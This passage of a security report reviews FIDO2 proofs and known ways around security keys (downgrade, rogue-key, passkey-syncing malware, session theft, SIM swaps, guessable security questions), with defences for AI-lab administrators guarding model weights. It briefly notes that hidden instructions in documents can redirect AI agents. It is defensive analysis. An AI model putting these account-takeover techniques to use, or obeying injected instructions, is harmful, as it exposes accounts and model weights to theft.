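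*FIDO2, CTAP 2.1, and WebAuthn 2* extended the analysis to newer versions of both protocols, using a more detailed model that includes registration without attestation. In *Privacy and Security of FIDO2 Revisited*, Barbosa, Boldyreva and colleagues (2025) then found gaps in the earlier work, including their own. Their first proof assumed that each authenticator has a unique attestation key that servers recognise in advance, but manufacturers don't build authenticators that way. The proof for the newer versions assumed that an attacker only listens during registration, and they found a counterexample to its claim about CTAP.

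These assumptions matter because of the rogue-key attack, in which simple malware replaces the authenticator's last message during registration, so the server files the attacker's public key under the administrator's name. The 2025 paper proves that the authenticator that registered a credential must take part in every later login with it, but current FIDO2 does not guarantee that this authenticator belongs to the administrator. The paper proposes a small change, appending a code to the authenticator's replies so that the browser can detect tampering, and proves that this version resists rogue-key attacks.

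*CTRAPS* (2024) describes further attacks on CTAP, in which a hostile program poses as a legitimate one or gets the user to authorise a different command from the one she intended. The formal analyses did not cover these attacks, which work whatever signature scheme FIDO2 uses. The paper recommends changing the specification itself. The problem can therefore fairly be called a protocol flaw, but it is in the local link between computer and authenticator and does not affect the signature that protects against false websites.

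Administrators usually log in through an identity provider, and the proofs don't cover that whole process. Barbosa and colleagues said in their first paper that their results don't apply directly to this kind of login. The proofs also don't cover a compromised computer. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) reports an earlier finding that FIDO2 is not provably secure against malware.

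### Ways around the signature

**Fallback and enrolment.** The easiest way past a security key is to get the administrator to log in another way. In a downgrade attack, a false site relays the real login page but hides the passkey option or makes it appear to fail, so she falls back on a password and code. Biometric Update's *Google passkey attack exposes credential enrollment weak spot* describes a criminal toolkit whose seller demonstrates this on a Google account that already had a passkey. The victim used an app code instead, and six seconds after the login the attacker had registered his own passkey, which would survive a password change. The attack bypasses FIDO2 without stealing or misusing the victim's passkey. Researchers at the security company Abnormal AI studied the seller's material but did not reproduce the attack, and Google says a new passkey may not work for up to seven days.

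Grafnetter found that Windows 11 wrote complete signed login responses to an event log that ordinary users could read. Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, did not enforce the rules against reusing those responses. An attacker could take an administrator's response from the log and submit it again, even if the administrator's company required phishing-resistant login. The private keys stayed in the authenticators, and the log held signatures limited in time and audience, as a correction in *Pass-the-Passkey* (Zahn, 2026) explains. *Pass-the-Passkey Bypasses MFA Without Breaking FIDO2* reports that updates in July 2026 made the logged responses useless for this attack. A server that follows the standard rejects an old challenge, so this was a failure of implementation, and a worrying one because Microsoft helped write the standard.

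**Malware and synced passkeys.** Passkeys are designed to be "unusable unless the user is present and consenting" (Microsoft, *World Passkey Day*, 2026), but Olshtein's *Pass the Passkey* (2026) showed malware on a Windows computer obtaining valid signatures from Google's synced passkeys without any user gesture. Google keeps the private keys encrypted, and a cloud service decrypts and uses them at a trusted computer's request. The malware, running without special privileges, had the computer's own security chip sign that request.

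The resulting login response was genuine except that the flag recording a PIN or biometric check was unset. GitHub rejected it. eBay had asked for user verification but didn't check the flag, so it let the researcher in until it fixed the fault. Grafnetter's review of earlier research mentions the same mistake at microsoft.com in 2020.

Olshtein also forced a computer to enrol with Google's service again and registered his own verification key. The service didn't require attestation that the key came from secure hardware, so he could then log in as the victim from his own machine, with the flag set. He also recovered the master key that protects all of an account's synced passkeys. Google has since removed the master key from the browser's logs, but it still enters the computer's memory during enrolment. Android Authority's *Think passkeys protect you from hacking and malware?* (2026) reports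 that a stolen master key can't be replaced. ETV Bharat's *Google Passkeys Can Be Hacked Without Fingerprint Or PIN, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports no evidence that real attackers have used these methods. All of them exploit the provider's syncing system rather than the login protocol itself, and all require malware on the victim's computer first.

Device-bound keys are safer, but malware can still prompt the user to approve a request. Most security keys have no screen, so a touch authorises whatever the computer has sent. Grafnetter cites a 2024 study in which a deceptive on-screen overlay led roughly 95% of participants to approve a login that the attacker had started. His own work includes flooding a user with genuine-looking Windows prompts until she accepts one. *Borrowing Windows Hello keys for authentication and persistence* describes using the key behind Windows' built-in login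 as a passkey from a compromised session. Registering a new device in Entra ID now requires a token that isn't bound to an existing device, and the article aims to overcome this obstacle.

**Approval of a second device.** Some systems let a person log in a device that has no browser, such as a server or a meeting-room screen. The device displays a short code, which the user enters on her laptop before logging in and approving the request. An attacker can start this process on his own machine and send her the code. If she enters it and approves, every check succeeds because she is using the genuine site and her own security key, and the service issues a token to the attacker's machine. FIDO2 also lets a phone log in a nearby computer, but it requires Bluetooth contact between the two, so sending a picture of the login code to someone in another city doesn't work. Grafnetter lists a 2025 attack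 that hijacks this local connection by linking the victim's authenticator to the attacker's computer. The attack exploits a weakness in the CTAP link and presumably requires somebody within range.

**Stolen sessions.** Theft of a session token also goes around the protocol, whose work ended when the server accepted the signature.

Researchers have recovered a private key from Google's Titan security key by measuring physical side effects of its calculations, an attack that requires skill, equipment and possession of the device. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (2026) tested two other attacks. One used a corrupted authenticator that generates keys the attacker already has. The other tampered with the browser's list of trusted certificate authorities so that a false site could appear under the real address. Both worked but took substantial effort and resources, and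 the paper concludes that the claim that FIDO2 resists phishing "largely holds true". The attacker must corrupt the authenticator or the computer before a false site is useful.

### Matching defences

Fallback login methods deserve attention first because they can cancel the benefit of everything else. Suppose an administrator can log in with either a security key or a texted code, and an attacker can defeat the key with probability 0.001 and the code with probability 0.2 (these figures are invented). If the two are independent, the attacker's chance of getting in is 1 − 0.999 × 0.8, or about 0.2. The key therefore adds almost no protection until the company disables the code at the server. Account recovery is also a fallback and needs the same treatment.

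Enrolling a new key must require approval with an existing one. For administrators, the company can also require attestation, impose a waiting period and alert the security team. Grafnetter recommends device-bound passkeys and attestation for high-value accounts, and also recommends monitoring new registrations.

A device-bound session token soon stops working if it is copied to another computer. At login, the browser creates a key pair in the computer's security chip, and the server ties the session to the public key. The browser must then keep proving that it has the private key, either with each request or whenever it renews a short-lived cookie. However, if an attacker completes the login with a relayed code, the server binds the session to the attacker's computer, so token binding complements phishing-resistant login but can't replace it. Malware that stays on the administrator's own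 machine can also keep using the session from there.

Short sessions limit how long a copied token works. A thief who copies one at a random moment in a fixed 12-hour session can use it for six hours on average, compared with seven and a half minutes in a 15-minute session. The shorter session could stop him from moving terabytes of data, unless he first uses the token to grant access to another account, which takes seconds.

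For this reason the company should also require fresh authentication for each sensitive action, such as adding an authenticator, changing who may read weights or exporting a checkpoint. An attacker who has only a stolen session then cannot take these actions. Malware can still wait for the administrator to make a legitimate request and substitute its own, and because the key has no screen to show the change, she will touch it to approve. *FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) proposes showing the transaction details on a second device, and gives a machine-checked proof that this is secure if at least one of the two devices is uncompromised. The full guarantee requires the user to read what the second device displays. Approval by a colleague on a separate computer gives some of the same protection.

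Most of the remaining attacks begin with malware, so the laptop needs defending. The identity provider can restrict administrator logins to managed devices, whose software the company controls. Grafnetter advises blocking unapproved programs and browser extensions, which closes many of the routes he describes. A stricter company would give administrators a separate computer for privileged work, with no email or general browsing. That is tiresome for people who switch between tasks all day, but it is hard to see what else would contain malware that can wait for a touch. Approval of second devices is easier to deal with because the company can disable it for administrator accounts.

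### Credentials that no person uses

Most programs that read model weights do so without anyone logging in. A training job may load its last checkpoint under a service account, which is an account assigned to software. Other programs present an API key, a long secret string that works for whoever holds it. Nobody is there to touch a security key, so a company can give one to every employee without changing how these programs authenticate. An API key that an administrator once pasted into a script may have her permissions but no expiry date or second factor.

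Companies can replace many of these strings with credentials that last minutes. The cloud or cluster can issue one to each job after checking which program it is and which machine it runs on. This leaves no permanent secret to leak, though an intruder who can start jobs can still obtain a credential by starting one. A service account that loads weights for customers' requests does not need to change permissions or write to outside storage, and withholding those rights limits the damage if somebody hijacks it. The company also needs an inventory of these accounts with a named person responsible for each, or the accounts will outlast the projects that created them.

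AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, make authentication harder. An agent often works with a token delegated by an employee, so the logs may show its actions under the employee's name. It also reads documents and web pages, and a hostile instruction hidden in one of them can redirect it. Authentication doesn't help there, because the agent's credentials are still valid. Giving each agent its own short-lived identity with few permissions would at least make its actions traceable and limit what it can do. If an agent can trigger a request for a person's security key, that person also needs to see what they are approving.

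Standards for identifying and authorising software and AI agents are at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents in a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. In February 2026 they were still asking organisations how they identify agents, what authority they give them and how they audit their actions.

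## Experiments on guessing, researching and impersonating

Researchers can measure how often impostors pass an identity check by having people try to pass it as someone else. Some have asked a user's friends to answer personal questions about her, others have worked out answers from public records, and one team called phone companies to ask them to move numbers to new SIM cards. Nearly all the accounts and facts they tested belonged to ordinary consumers, so the results are better evidence about the checks than about administrators.

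### Friends, partners and acquaintances

In 2009, AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo used personal questions to reset webmail passwords. Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It's no secret*, asked participants to answer the four companies' questions, then asked people who knew them to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom participants would not have trusted with their passwords guessed 17% of the answers. People they did trust guessed 28%, according to *Are Your “Secret Questions” Too Easily Answered?*, a blog post quoting a press report.

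The 17% is a share of answers, not of people or attempts, so it doesn't directly give the chance that a particular acquaintance gets into a particular account. The sample was also small, so the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower. The blog post says the whole study had 130 people, and Science 2.0's *New Scientist reports on a study that shows how bad “secret questions* says the untrusted acquaintances were guessing for 32 webmail users.

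People closer to the user guess answers correctly more often. *Personal knowledge questions for fallback authentication* (Rabkin, 2008) describes a 1991 experiment by Haga and Zviran in which romantic partners, allowed one guess per question, were right 38% of the time, half as often as the users themselves. *Security Strength Indicator in Fallback Authentication* (Senarath, Arachchilage and Gupta, 2017) summarises a test of 86 students at Massey University. Each student named a parent, partner or other close person, who guessed 39.5% of the answers on average. The students themselves recalled 80% two weeks later.

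Dividing the user's own success rate by the guesser's shows how much a correct answer is worth as evidence.

| Who guessed | Answers guessed | Answers the user recalled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance not trusted with the password | 17% | 80% | 4.7 |
| Trusted acquaintance | 28% | 80% | 2.9 |
| Romantic partner | 38% | about 76% | 2 |
| Parent, partner or other close person | 39.5% | 80% | 2 |

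The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions and tested recall after different delays. Still, if a help desk initially considers a caller equally likely to be the administrator or her former partner, one correct answer makes the administrator only twice as likely as the former partner.

The Massey students also tried word associations, in which the user stores the word that a prompt brings to mind. The students could reproduce 39% of their own associations, and their chosen guessers got only 7%. The ratio of recall to guessing, about 5.6, was better, but a system built on these associations would turn away the right person more often than it let her in.

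None of these experiments recruited colleagues as a separate group. But a colleague may well know the details of someone's employment that a help desk asks for better than a partner knows the name of that person's first pet.

### Forgetting, lying and common answers

Participants in the webmail study forgot 20% of their own answers within six months. An administrator might register her answers on her first day and not need them for years, so her recall could be worse.

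Forgetting also weakens security, because services have to tolerate some wrong answers from real users. Suppose a service asks three questions, the user remembers each answer with probability 0.8, and an untrusted acquaintance guesses each correctly with probability 0.17. Assume the answers are independent. If the service requires all three, the user passes only 51% of the time and the acquaintance 0.5%. The service will probably consider the user's pass rate too low and accept two out of three. The user then passes 90% of the time, but the acquaintance passes 7.7% of the time, about 16 times as often as before.

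Badly worded questions have a similar effect. Rabkin judged about 30% of the questions he collected from banks to be ambiguous, meaning that many people could truthfully give more than one answer. A service that asks such questions has to allow more attempts, and an impostor gets them too.

Users could in principle protect themselves by giving false answers. When Rabkin surveyed 46 people, most of whom banked online often, 38% said they always answered truthfully and only 13% said they usually gave false answers. When choosing a question, 70% considered memorability very important and 44% considered security very important. Three-quarters were graduates and a fifth had taken a course in computer security, so Rabkin regarded their caution as a rough upper limit on the public's. The group may represent administrators better than it represents the public, and it was not especially careful. False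 answers often don't help anyway, since Bonneau and colleagues found at Google that people alter their answers in predictable ways.

Strangers can guess answers that many people share. In the webmail study, someone could guess 13% of answers within five tries by using the most popular answers among the other participants. Schechter and colleagues attribute this partly to their participants living in the same area, where people presumably share things such as sports teams and schools. That is a good reason to discount the figure for a consumer service with users all over the world, but a weaker one for an AI company whose administrators mostly live around one city and went to a handful of universities.

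According to a study passage quoted in Dark Reading's *Study*, users are less likely to choose questions that are hard to guess, and less likely to remember the answers if they do.

### Answers that anyone can look up

Between November 2007 and February 2008, Rabkin had volunteers go through password recovery on their own accounts at 20 financial websites to find out what banks were asking. Fifteen of the sites used security questions, and he collected a little over 200 personal questions from them. Nearly a third of these asked for somebody's name.

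He called a question guessable if one answer would be right for more than 1% of Americans. At most of the institutions, at least a third of the questions were guessable, so someone who knew nothing about the customer would guess correctly on the first try at least 0.3% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100,000 bank customers would get into 300 accounts, but one who tried a company's 20 administrators would have about a 6% chance of getting into even one. An attacker who wants model weights therefore has more reason to research the administrators.

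Rabkin classified about 12% of the questions as automatically attackable, because the answer would appear in a fixed field of a social-network profile. He judged that a person willing to search could answer many more. Of the questions whose answers people could be expected to remember, slightly over 70% were attackable by one of these methods, compared with 25% of the rest. The facts that people remember easily are also the ones that they or others tend to write down. Rabkin made these judgements himself and did not try to answer anybody's questions, so the percentages are not success rates.

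**Family names.** In 2005, Griffith and Jakobsson showed in *Messin’ with Texas Deriving Mother’s Maiden Names Using Public Records* how much public records alone could reveal about mothers' maiden names. Texas published parents' names on birth records after 50 years, which revealed the mother's maiden name for people born there between 1923 and 1949. For younger people, the researchers matched birth records with marriage records and counted how many maiden names remained possible.

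The researchers measured the uncertainty about a mother's maiden name in bits, starting from 12.92 bits with no records. Knowing only the person's surname reduced this to zero bits, or one possible name, for about 1% of the birth records. When they added the county and year of birth, and assumed that the parents had married in that county within the previous five years, one name remained for 29.8% of the records, about 2.4 million people. For 47.5%, the uncertainty was one bit or less, so the best guess had at least an even chance of being right. For people with a suffix such as "Jr.", whose father shares their first name, one name remained in 60.5% of cases. Using all their methods, the researchers deduced names for about 4.1 million Texans.

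If the parents had married somewhere else or long before, the one remaining name could be wrong. Griffith and Jakobsson acknowledge that a longer window would leave fewer people with a single name but make those deductions more reliable. So the 4.1 million figure is better read as an estimate of how many people were exposed than as a count of confirmed answers.

An administrator can do little about this kind of exposure, which depends on how rare her surname is and where her parents married. Someone born abroad would not appear in these birth records, which may help many staff at an international laboratory, though other countries keep registers too. Taking records offline doesn't undo the exposure. Texas removed its online birth indexes in 2000, but the researchers found partial copies on two other websites.

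**Social Security numbers.** The US government created the nine-digit Social Security number to track earnings, and businesses later began treating knowledge of it as proof of identity. In *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data*, Acquisti and Gross (2009) found that the digits followed patterns linked to a person's state and date of birth. They tested their predictions on more than half a million dead people's records, leaving each record out of the data used to predict it.

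"Predicting Social Security numbers from public data" reports correctly guessing the first five digits of a Social Security number on the first attempt for 44% of people born from 1989 to 2003, compared with 7% of those born from 1973 to 1988. Within 1,000 attempts, it reports finding the full number for 8.5% of the younger group and 0.8% of the older. The younger group is now roughly 22 to 37, an age range that probably includes many people who run training clusters.

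An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts is unlikely to get past a help desk that allows three. The first five digits are more worrying, because an attacker may be able to find the last four elsewhere and complete the number. Acquisti and Gross also caution that an attacker needs accurate birth data and a service that permits repeated tries. Rabkin reports that the government issues a new number only on proof of fraud, so a person whose number leaks will usually have to keep it.

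Attackers can find some answers to personal knowledge questions in leaked data, without deducing them. *Analyzing 4 Million Real-World Personal Knowledge Questions* (2015) examined 3.9 million answers that had leaked in plain text from a dating website. If someone gave the same answers to an employer, those answers are no longer secret, however obscure the facts.

**Automated searches.** These studies automated their searches long before modern language models, but the searches depended on records with fixed fields. Rabkin argued that personal security questions were strong because the answers, though often online, were in old home pages, newspaper profiles and club lists that a person had to find and read. He expected this protection to shrink as search improved.

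Language models can read such documents, so they can probably answer many of the questions that used to need a patient human, as well as the 12% that a program could answer from profiles. Rabkin's figures can't show how many, because he didn't assign a probability of success to those questions. A model could also confuse the administrator with someone of the same name, a difficulty that Rabkin foresaw for attackers who combine databases.

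A model that is good at profiling people may still be unable to answer a help desk's identity questions. It might infer from someone's writing that she lives in Toronto and works in computing, but the help desk may ask for her previous street address. A useful test would have a model research consenting employees to answer the questions their company actually asks, and would record the cost of each correct answer and how often the model was confidently wrong. Until a company has those results for its own questions, it seems safer to assume that an attacker can find the answers, because that assumption does little harm and the opposite mistake could lead to the theft of the weights.

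### Fifty calls to phone companies

Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, tested the checks meant to stop an attacker from taking over someone's phone number. They opened ten prepaid accounts with each of five US carriers and used them for at least a week. Between May and July 2019, research assistants called customer service and asked to move each number to a new SIM card. The simulated attacker knew only the victim's name and phone number, but could also influence some entries on the victim's account. Callers who couldn't answer a question claimed to have forgotten the answer or gave a wrong one.

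The carriers moved the number in 39 of the 50 cases.

| Carrier | Successes in 10 calls | Passed on recent calls | Passed on last payment | No check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Verizon | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Tracfone | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| US Mobile | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

An outsider can make a call or payment appear on somebody's account without logging in to it, and then cite this recent, seemingly private activity as proof of identity. Because the attacker creates the fact, it doesn't matter how little the victim has published about herself.

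The callers never passed more than one check, and they often failed others first. Adding questions usually makes impersonation harder, but when passing any one check is enough, each extra check the company offers improves an impostor's chances. If he has a 0.2 chance of passing each of three independent checks, he succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49.

The nine successes without any check were at Tracfone and US Mobile, whose software evidently let staff complete the change with no record that the caller had passed a check. Some staff also gave hints. One AT&T representative disclosed the months of two dates on the account and told the caller whether his guesses at the day were getting closer. A company can prevent both faults at its own help desk by hiding the answers from staff and having the system block a reset until the caller passes the check.

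All 11 failed attempts were at Tracfone and US Mobile, which mostly asked for facts found in public records, such as an address or date of birth. The simulated attacker could not answer because they had done no research. A real attacker might have looked the facts up, pretended to call from the victim's number or asked for a manager, so Lee and colleagues describe their results as a lower limit on what attackers could achieve.

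Ten calls per carrier is a small sample, so even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The accounts were also prepaid, which made up 21% of US wireless connections at the time. The team tried one contract account at each of three carriers in December 2019 and saw only tentative signs of stronger checks. An administrator with a phone contract may therefore have been better protected than the table suggests.

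T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers. All ten successes at T-Mobile had depended on call records, so the change would have blocked the method the callers used. For more than a decade, US regulations had barred carriers from relying on readily available biographical facts before disclosing a customer's call records, yet two of the carriers accepted personal information before moving the number itself. According to slides by Lee, the study's first author, the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, later cited the study in a rulemaking. The success rates reflect 2019 procedures, which carriers may have tightened since.

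### What a hijacked number or inbox opens

The same team examined 145 websites that offered login codes by text message. At 17 of them, some settings allowed an attacker to take over an account with a SIM swap alone, because the site would send both the password reset and the login code to the same number. Thirteen of the 17 recommended those settings or applied them by default. At 83 of the 145, the recommended or compulsory settings would let in an attacker who controlled the number and knew the password.

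Switching to a better method did not always help. Ten sites recommended a secure method but suggested text messages or personal questions as a backup. Seven enrolled users in texted codes without telling them, and kept them enrolled after they chose something else. An administrator at one of those seven could use an authenticator app without knowing that a texted code would also open her account.

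The sample left out services that required a business contract, so it missed most of the products that protect administrators. In the published version of the study, Lee and colleagues added an analysis of multi-factor products from three vendors that sell to companies, and concluded that two of them gave users too little control over the balance between security and convenience.

In a later experiment, described in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) created accounts at 71 websites, turned on multi-factor authentication and then acted as users who had lost the extra factor. They regained access to 52% of the accounts, and in most of those cases they needed only the associated email inbox. Because they owned the accounts, the figure partly reflects sites helping legitimate users. But an intruder who controlled the inbox could have made the same requests, and a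 site that granted them would have removed the extra protection for the intruder.

### Asking a colleague to help

Some recovery systems rely on people who know the user. In a trial described in Deccan Herald's *Secret questions make emails vulnerable*, 19 Hotmail users each chose several trustees, who could download recovery codes and pass them on if the user lost access. Seventeen of the 19 got back in, most within two days. That success rate was higher than the 80% the researchers gave for secret questions. The researchers then had acquaintances of the users ask the trustees for the codes, and many trustees handed them over. The report doesn't give the number, which would be imprecise with so few users, but companies that let one colleague vouch for another could be vulnerable to the same attack.

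The trustees complied with a request from someone they may have had no reason to suspect. A cloned voice could make such a request more persuasive when the listener knows how the administrator sounds. It would not have helped in the carrier calls, because the staff didn't know what the customer sounded like. The calls also can't show whether voice recognition would have helped the carriers, because the same assistant played both victim and attacker on each account.

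Readers of a voice-cloning experiment should check what the listeners were asked to do. People told to pick out fakes are more on guard than a help-desk worker with a queue of callers. A fair experiment would compare a cloned voice with an ordinary human impostor making the same request, and count a completed reset as success.

Tests of AI-written phishing need a similar human baseline. Click counts alone overstate the danger to an administrator who logs in with a security key and has no weaker fallback.

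### Participants and permissions

Ethical limits affected several of these results, usually by making the attacker weaker than a real one. The carrier team had approval from Princeton's ethics board and attacked only accounts it controlled. Rabkin did not fully explore how the recovery systems worked because his volunteers did not want to be locked out of their banks. Acquisti and Gross predicted the Social Security numbers of people who had died. None of the researchers called a bank with a stranger's maiden name to test whether it would give them access to the account, though that is the step that matters to the victim.

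The guessing studies have a different weakness, which is that their participants have different incentives from real impostors. A friend in an experiment has no particular reason to spend a weekend searching old photographs for a pet's name, whereas an angry former partner might. But the friend also risks nothing by guessing wrongly, while a real impostor may fear that a failed attempt will alert the victim. The first effect would make the studies understate the threat and the second would make them overstate it, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

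Administrators are probably more careful than the students and webmail users in these studies, but also easier to research. A help-desk worker at a small laboratory may recognise the caller, which no one at a carrier's call centre could do, but one at a large company probably won't.

A laboratory can measure some of this itself. If an administrator and the head of the help desk consent, it can have a colleague try to get the administrator's login reset using only public information, and repeat the test often enough to estimate the success rate. The staff who take the calls need to know in advance that such tests happen, though not when, and the laboratory should treat a successful impersonation as a fault in the procedure, not in the person who answered.

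## Records and audits of systems in use

Google, Microsoft and the US tax agency have published counts of how often people got through their identity checks. These records cover far more attempts than an experiment could, and they involve real attackers. But nobody assigned attackers to checks at random, and a takeover was counted only if somebody noticed it.

### Personal questions at Google

To work out how well a stranger could guess the answers to personal questions, Bonneau and colleagues studied hundreds of millions of answers from Google users. They used about 11 million account recovery attempts from 2013 to see how often people remembered their own answers.

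An attacker could guess an English speaker's favourite food on the first try 19.7% of the time by answering "pizza", according to *New Research*, Google's own account of its work on security questions (Bursztein and Caron, 2015). With ten guesses, an attacker could find a Spanish speaker's father's middle name 21% of the time and a Korean speaker's city of birth 39% of the time. An attacker could rank the answers without Google's data. The researchers paid $100 to ask 1,000 people two of the questions online, got the replies in less than a day, and found that the resulting list worked very well for guessing.

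Questions whose answers ought to be unique were easier to guess than expected. A single guess at an English speaker's frequent-flyer number would succeed 4.2% of the time, because people who invent a number tend to invent the same ones. Bursztein and Caron say that 37% of people give false answers to make them harder to guess, but in the abstract by Bonneau and colleagues, the figure seems to cover only people who admitted to giving false answers. Google's data are private, but *Analyzing 4 Million Real-World Personal Knowledge Questions* confirmed earlier findings of this kind using answers leaked from a dating site.

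Among English-speaking users in the United States, 40% could not recall their answers to secret questions when they needed them. The answers that were hardest to guess were also the hardest to remember, with recall of 22% for a library card number and 9% for a frequent-flyer number. Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* reports that the success rate for "Favorite Food?" fell from 74% after a month to 53% after three months and 47% after a year.

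The same American users succeeded at account recovery about 81% of the time with a texted code and about 75% with an emailed code, against 61% with security questions. In France, the success rate for questions was 44%. The comparison between codes and questions isn't quite fair, because only people who had registered a phone or a second inbox could receive a code, and they may be more organised than the rest. Some of the failed attempts also presumably came from impostors, which would make the real owners look more forgetful than they were.

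Google also calculated the success rates for asking two questions together, which it never does. With city of birth and father's middle name, the two easiest to remember, users would answer both correctly 59% of the time, and an attacker with ten guesses would succeed 1% of the time. Both figures are the products of the rates for the separate questions. The 1% therefore applies to a stranger guessing from a list of popular answers, not to someone with information about the administrator.

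### Login challenges and three kinds of attacker

When a login looks suspicious, Google asks for further proof, called a challenge. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how often hijackers failed these challenges between February and May 2018. It covered 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers who had stolen a valid password, and 453 to attackers targeting 214 specific people. The last column of the table gives the share of challenges that apparently legitimate users passed when logging in from a new device and network.

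| Challenge | Bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped | Real users who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | 2 of 2 | – |
| Prompt on a registered phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) | 38% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) | 62% |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | – | – |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% (±3) | – | 5% |
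| Security question | – | 93% (±4) | – | 48% |
| Naming the registered email address | 73% (±2) | 68% | 79% (±26) | 66% |
| Naming the registered phone number | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) | 65% |
| Last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | – | 77% (±7) |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals in percentage points, left out where they are one point or less. A dash means that the researchers had too few cases or that the challenge didn't arise.

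The ranking changes because the three attackers have different information. A bot has little more than a password from an old breach. Breaches also contain email addresses, which is probably why bots could give the registered address 27% of the time, but the bots in this sample didn't have phone numbers or login locations. A phisher's fake page can ask the victim for the phone number and usual location along with the password, so a challenge that stopped every bot stops at most a quarter of phishing attempts.

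Targeted attackers ask for the same things but take more care and spend more time on each victim. Texted codes failed to stop 4% of bulk phishing attacks and 24% of targeted attacks. Prompts failed less often. Doerfler and colleagues think this is because prompts show the user the device and location of the login, while a text message contains only the code. They also mention SIM swaps as a possible reason.

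The 93% for security questions is misleading. The phishers depended on their victims to supply the answers, and the victims had forgotten them. When phishers did submit an answer, it was wrong 78% of the time. Real users trying to recover an account passed the same challenge only 22% of the time. A question that most users can't answer would be of little use to a help desk, and an attacker who found the answer in a public register wouldn't need the victim to remember it.

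Dividing the real users' pass rate by the attackers' measures how strongly a pass suggests a real user, the same calculation used for friends and partners in the guessing experiments. Against bulk phishing, the ratio is 38 to 1 for a prompt and about 16 to 1 for a texted code. Against targeted attackers, it falls to about 4 to 1 for the prompt and 2.6 to 1 for the code. When asked for the last login location, phishers passed 90% of the time and real users 77%, so the ratio is below one and a correct answer was slight evidence that the person was a phisher. These ratios are rough because the real users' figures include people who gave up and perhaps a few hijackers.

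The percentages are also per challenge, and an attacker may face several. Successful targeted attacks involved between one and nine. If a texted code stopped each attempt independently with probability 0.76, an account would survive three attempts with probability 0.76³, or about 44%. For prompts the figure would be 73%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a victim who sees through the first message will be suspicious of the second, but persistence clearly helps. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), Google's summary of the project, describes groups that charged about $750 to break into one account and kept trying for more than a month. It reports that Google's automatic protections prevented at most 66% of the targeted attacks studied, which is lower than the rate for a single texted code.

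Those attackers were cheap, and someone who wants weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to train could afford to spend far more than $750 on an administrator. The 76% and 90% figures therefore probably overstate how well she would be protected. The defences also date from 2018, and attackers adapt. Milka, a Google engineer who works on preventing takeovers, has presented evidence that attackers collect the data that risk checks rely on, as well as responses to the challenges.

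Login challenges locked out many legitimate users, at least for a while. Only 47.8% of challenged logins succeeded in the same session, though 97.3% of users got in within a week. According to Thomas and Moscicki, 38% of users in one experiment didn't have their phone with them when challenged.

People who had enrolled in two-factor login, and so expected to need a device, did much better. Their same-session success rate was 88.2%, close to the 89.5% for passwords alone. But they completed only 67% of security key challenges. Almost nobody who tried to use a key failed, so in most of the uncompleted challenges people skipped the request or abandoned the login, presumably often because they didn't have the key with them.

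### Security keys for Google's own staff

The table contains little evidence on security keys. A margin of 28 points suggests that only about a dozen of the phishing challenges involved a key. Both targeted attacks against keys failed, but that would happen about one time in 20 even if keys prevented only 22% of such attacks. The way the signature works is a better reason to expect keys to stop phishing.

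Google's deployment is much larger. It gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees, replacing one-time codes that came mostly from a small USB device. In the period it examined, 3% of logins with codes failed and none of those with keys did. Staff also logged in faster with keys. Support requests per person rose slightly as the rollout spread, then fell, and were higher for codes than for keys wherever records exist. Google bought about two keys per employee, one for each computer, and judged the extra hardware worth the cost. Its support staff estimated that the change saved thousands of hours a year.

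These measurements cover login time, failed logins and support, not takeovers. Google acknowledged at the time that the security benefit was hard to quantify because it consists of things that didn't happen. Doerfler and colleagues later summarised the work as finding better security as well as faster logins, but of these two it measured only login speed.

In a well-known 2018 report on takeovers, HotHardware's *Google Leverages Hardware Security Keys To Protect Employees From Phishing Scams* stated that Google had given keys to all of its 85,000 workers and that no accounts had been compromised since. This is Google's claim about itself, and it came without a count of attacks, a method for detecting takeovers or, most importantly, a figure for the years before. The starting date is also unclear. Krebs on Security (2018) reports that employees relied on codes from an app before 2017, whereas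 Google's deployment records show most of the company using keys by the end of 2015.

The significance of zero successful attacks depends on how many serious attacks were attempted. Thomas and Moscicki estimated that one user in a million faces a targeted attack of the kind they studied. At that rate, the expected number of attacks on Google's 85,000 staff would be less than 0.1. Google's staff are surely more attractive targets than the average user. If they were a hundred times as likely to be targeted, the expected number would be eight or nine. A defence that stopped 90% of attacks, as phone prompts did, would still have about a 40% chance of stopping all of them.

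A record of zero would be strong evidence if staff faced hundreds of such attacks. Google's staff may well have, given the company's size and interest to foreign governments, but the public can't check. Thomas and Moscicki made a similar claim about customers, that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during their investigation. That claim doesn't cover people who had a key but also kept a weaker method.

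### Multifactor authentication at Microsoft

The study closest to an administrator's situation concerns workplace accounts. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt and colleagues, who all worked for Microsoft, examined users of the company's identity provider, then called Azure Active Directory, from April to September 2022. They estimated that 1.0071% of accounts without multifactor authentication were taken over in those five months, compared with 0.0079% of accounts with it, a rate 99.22% lower.

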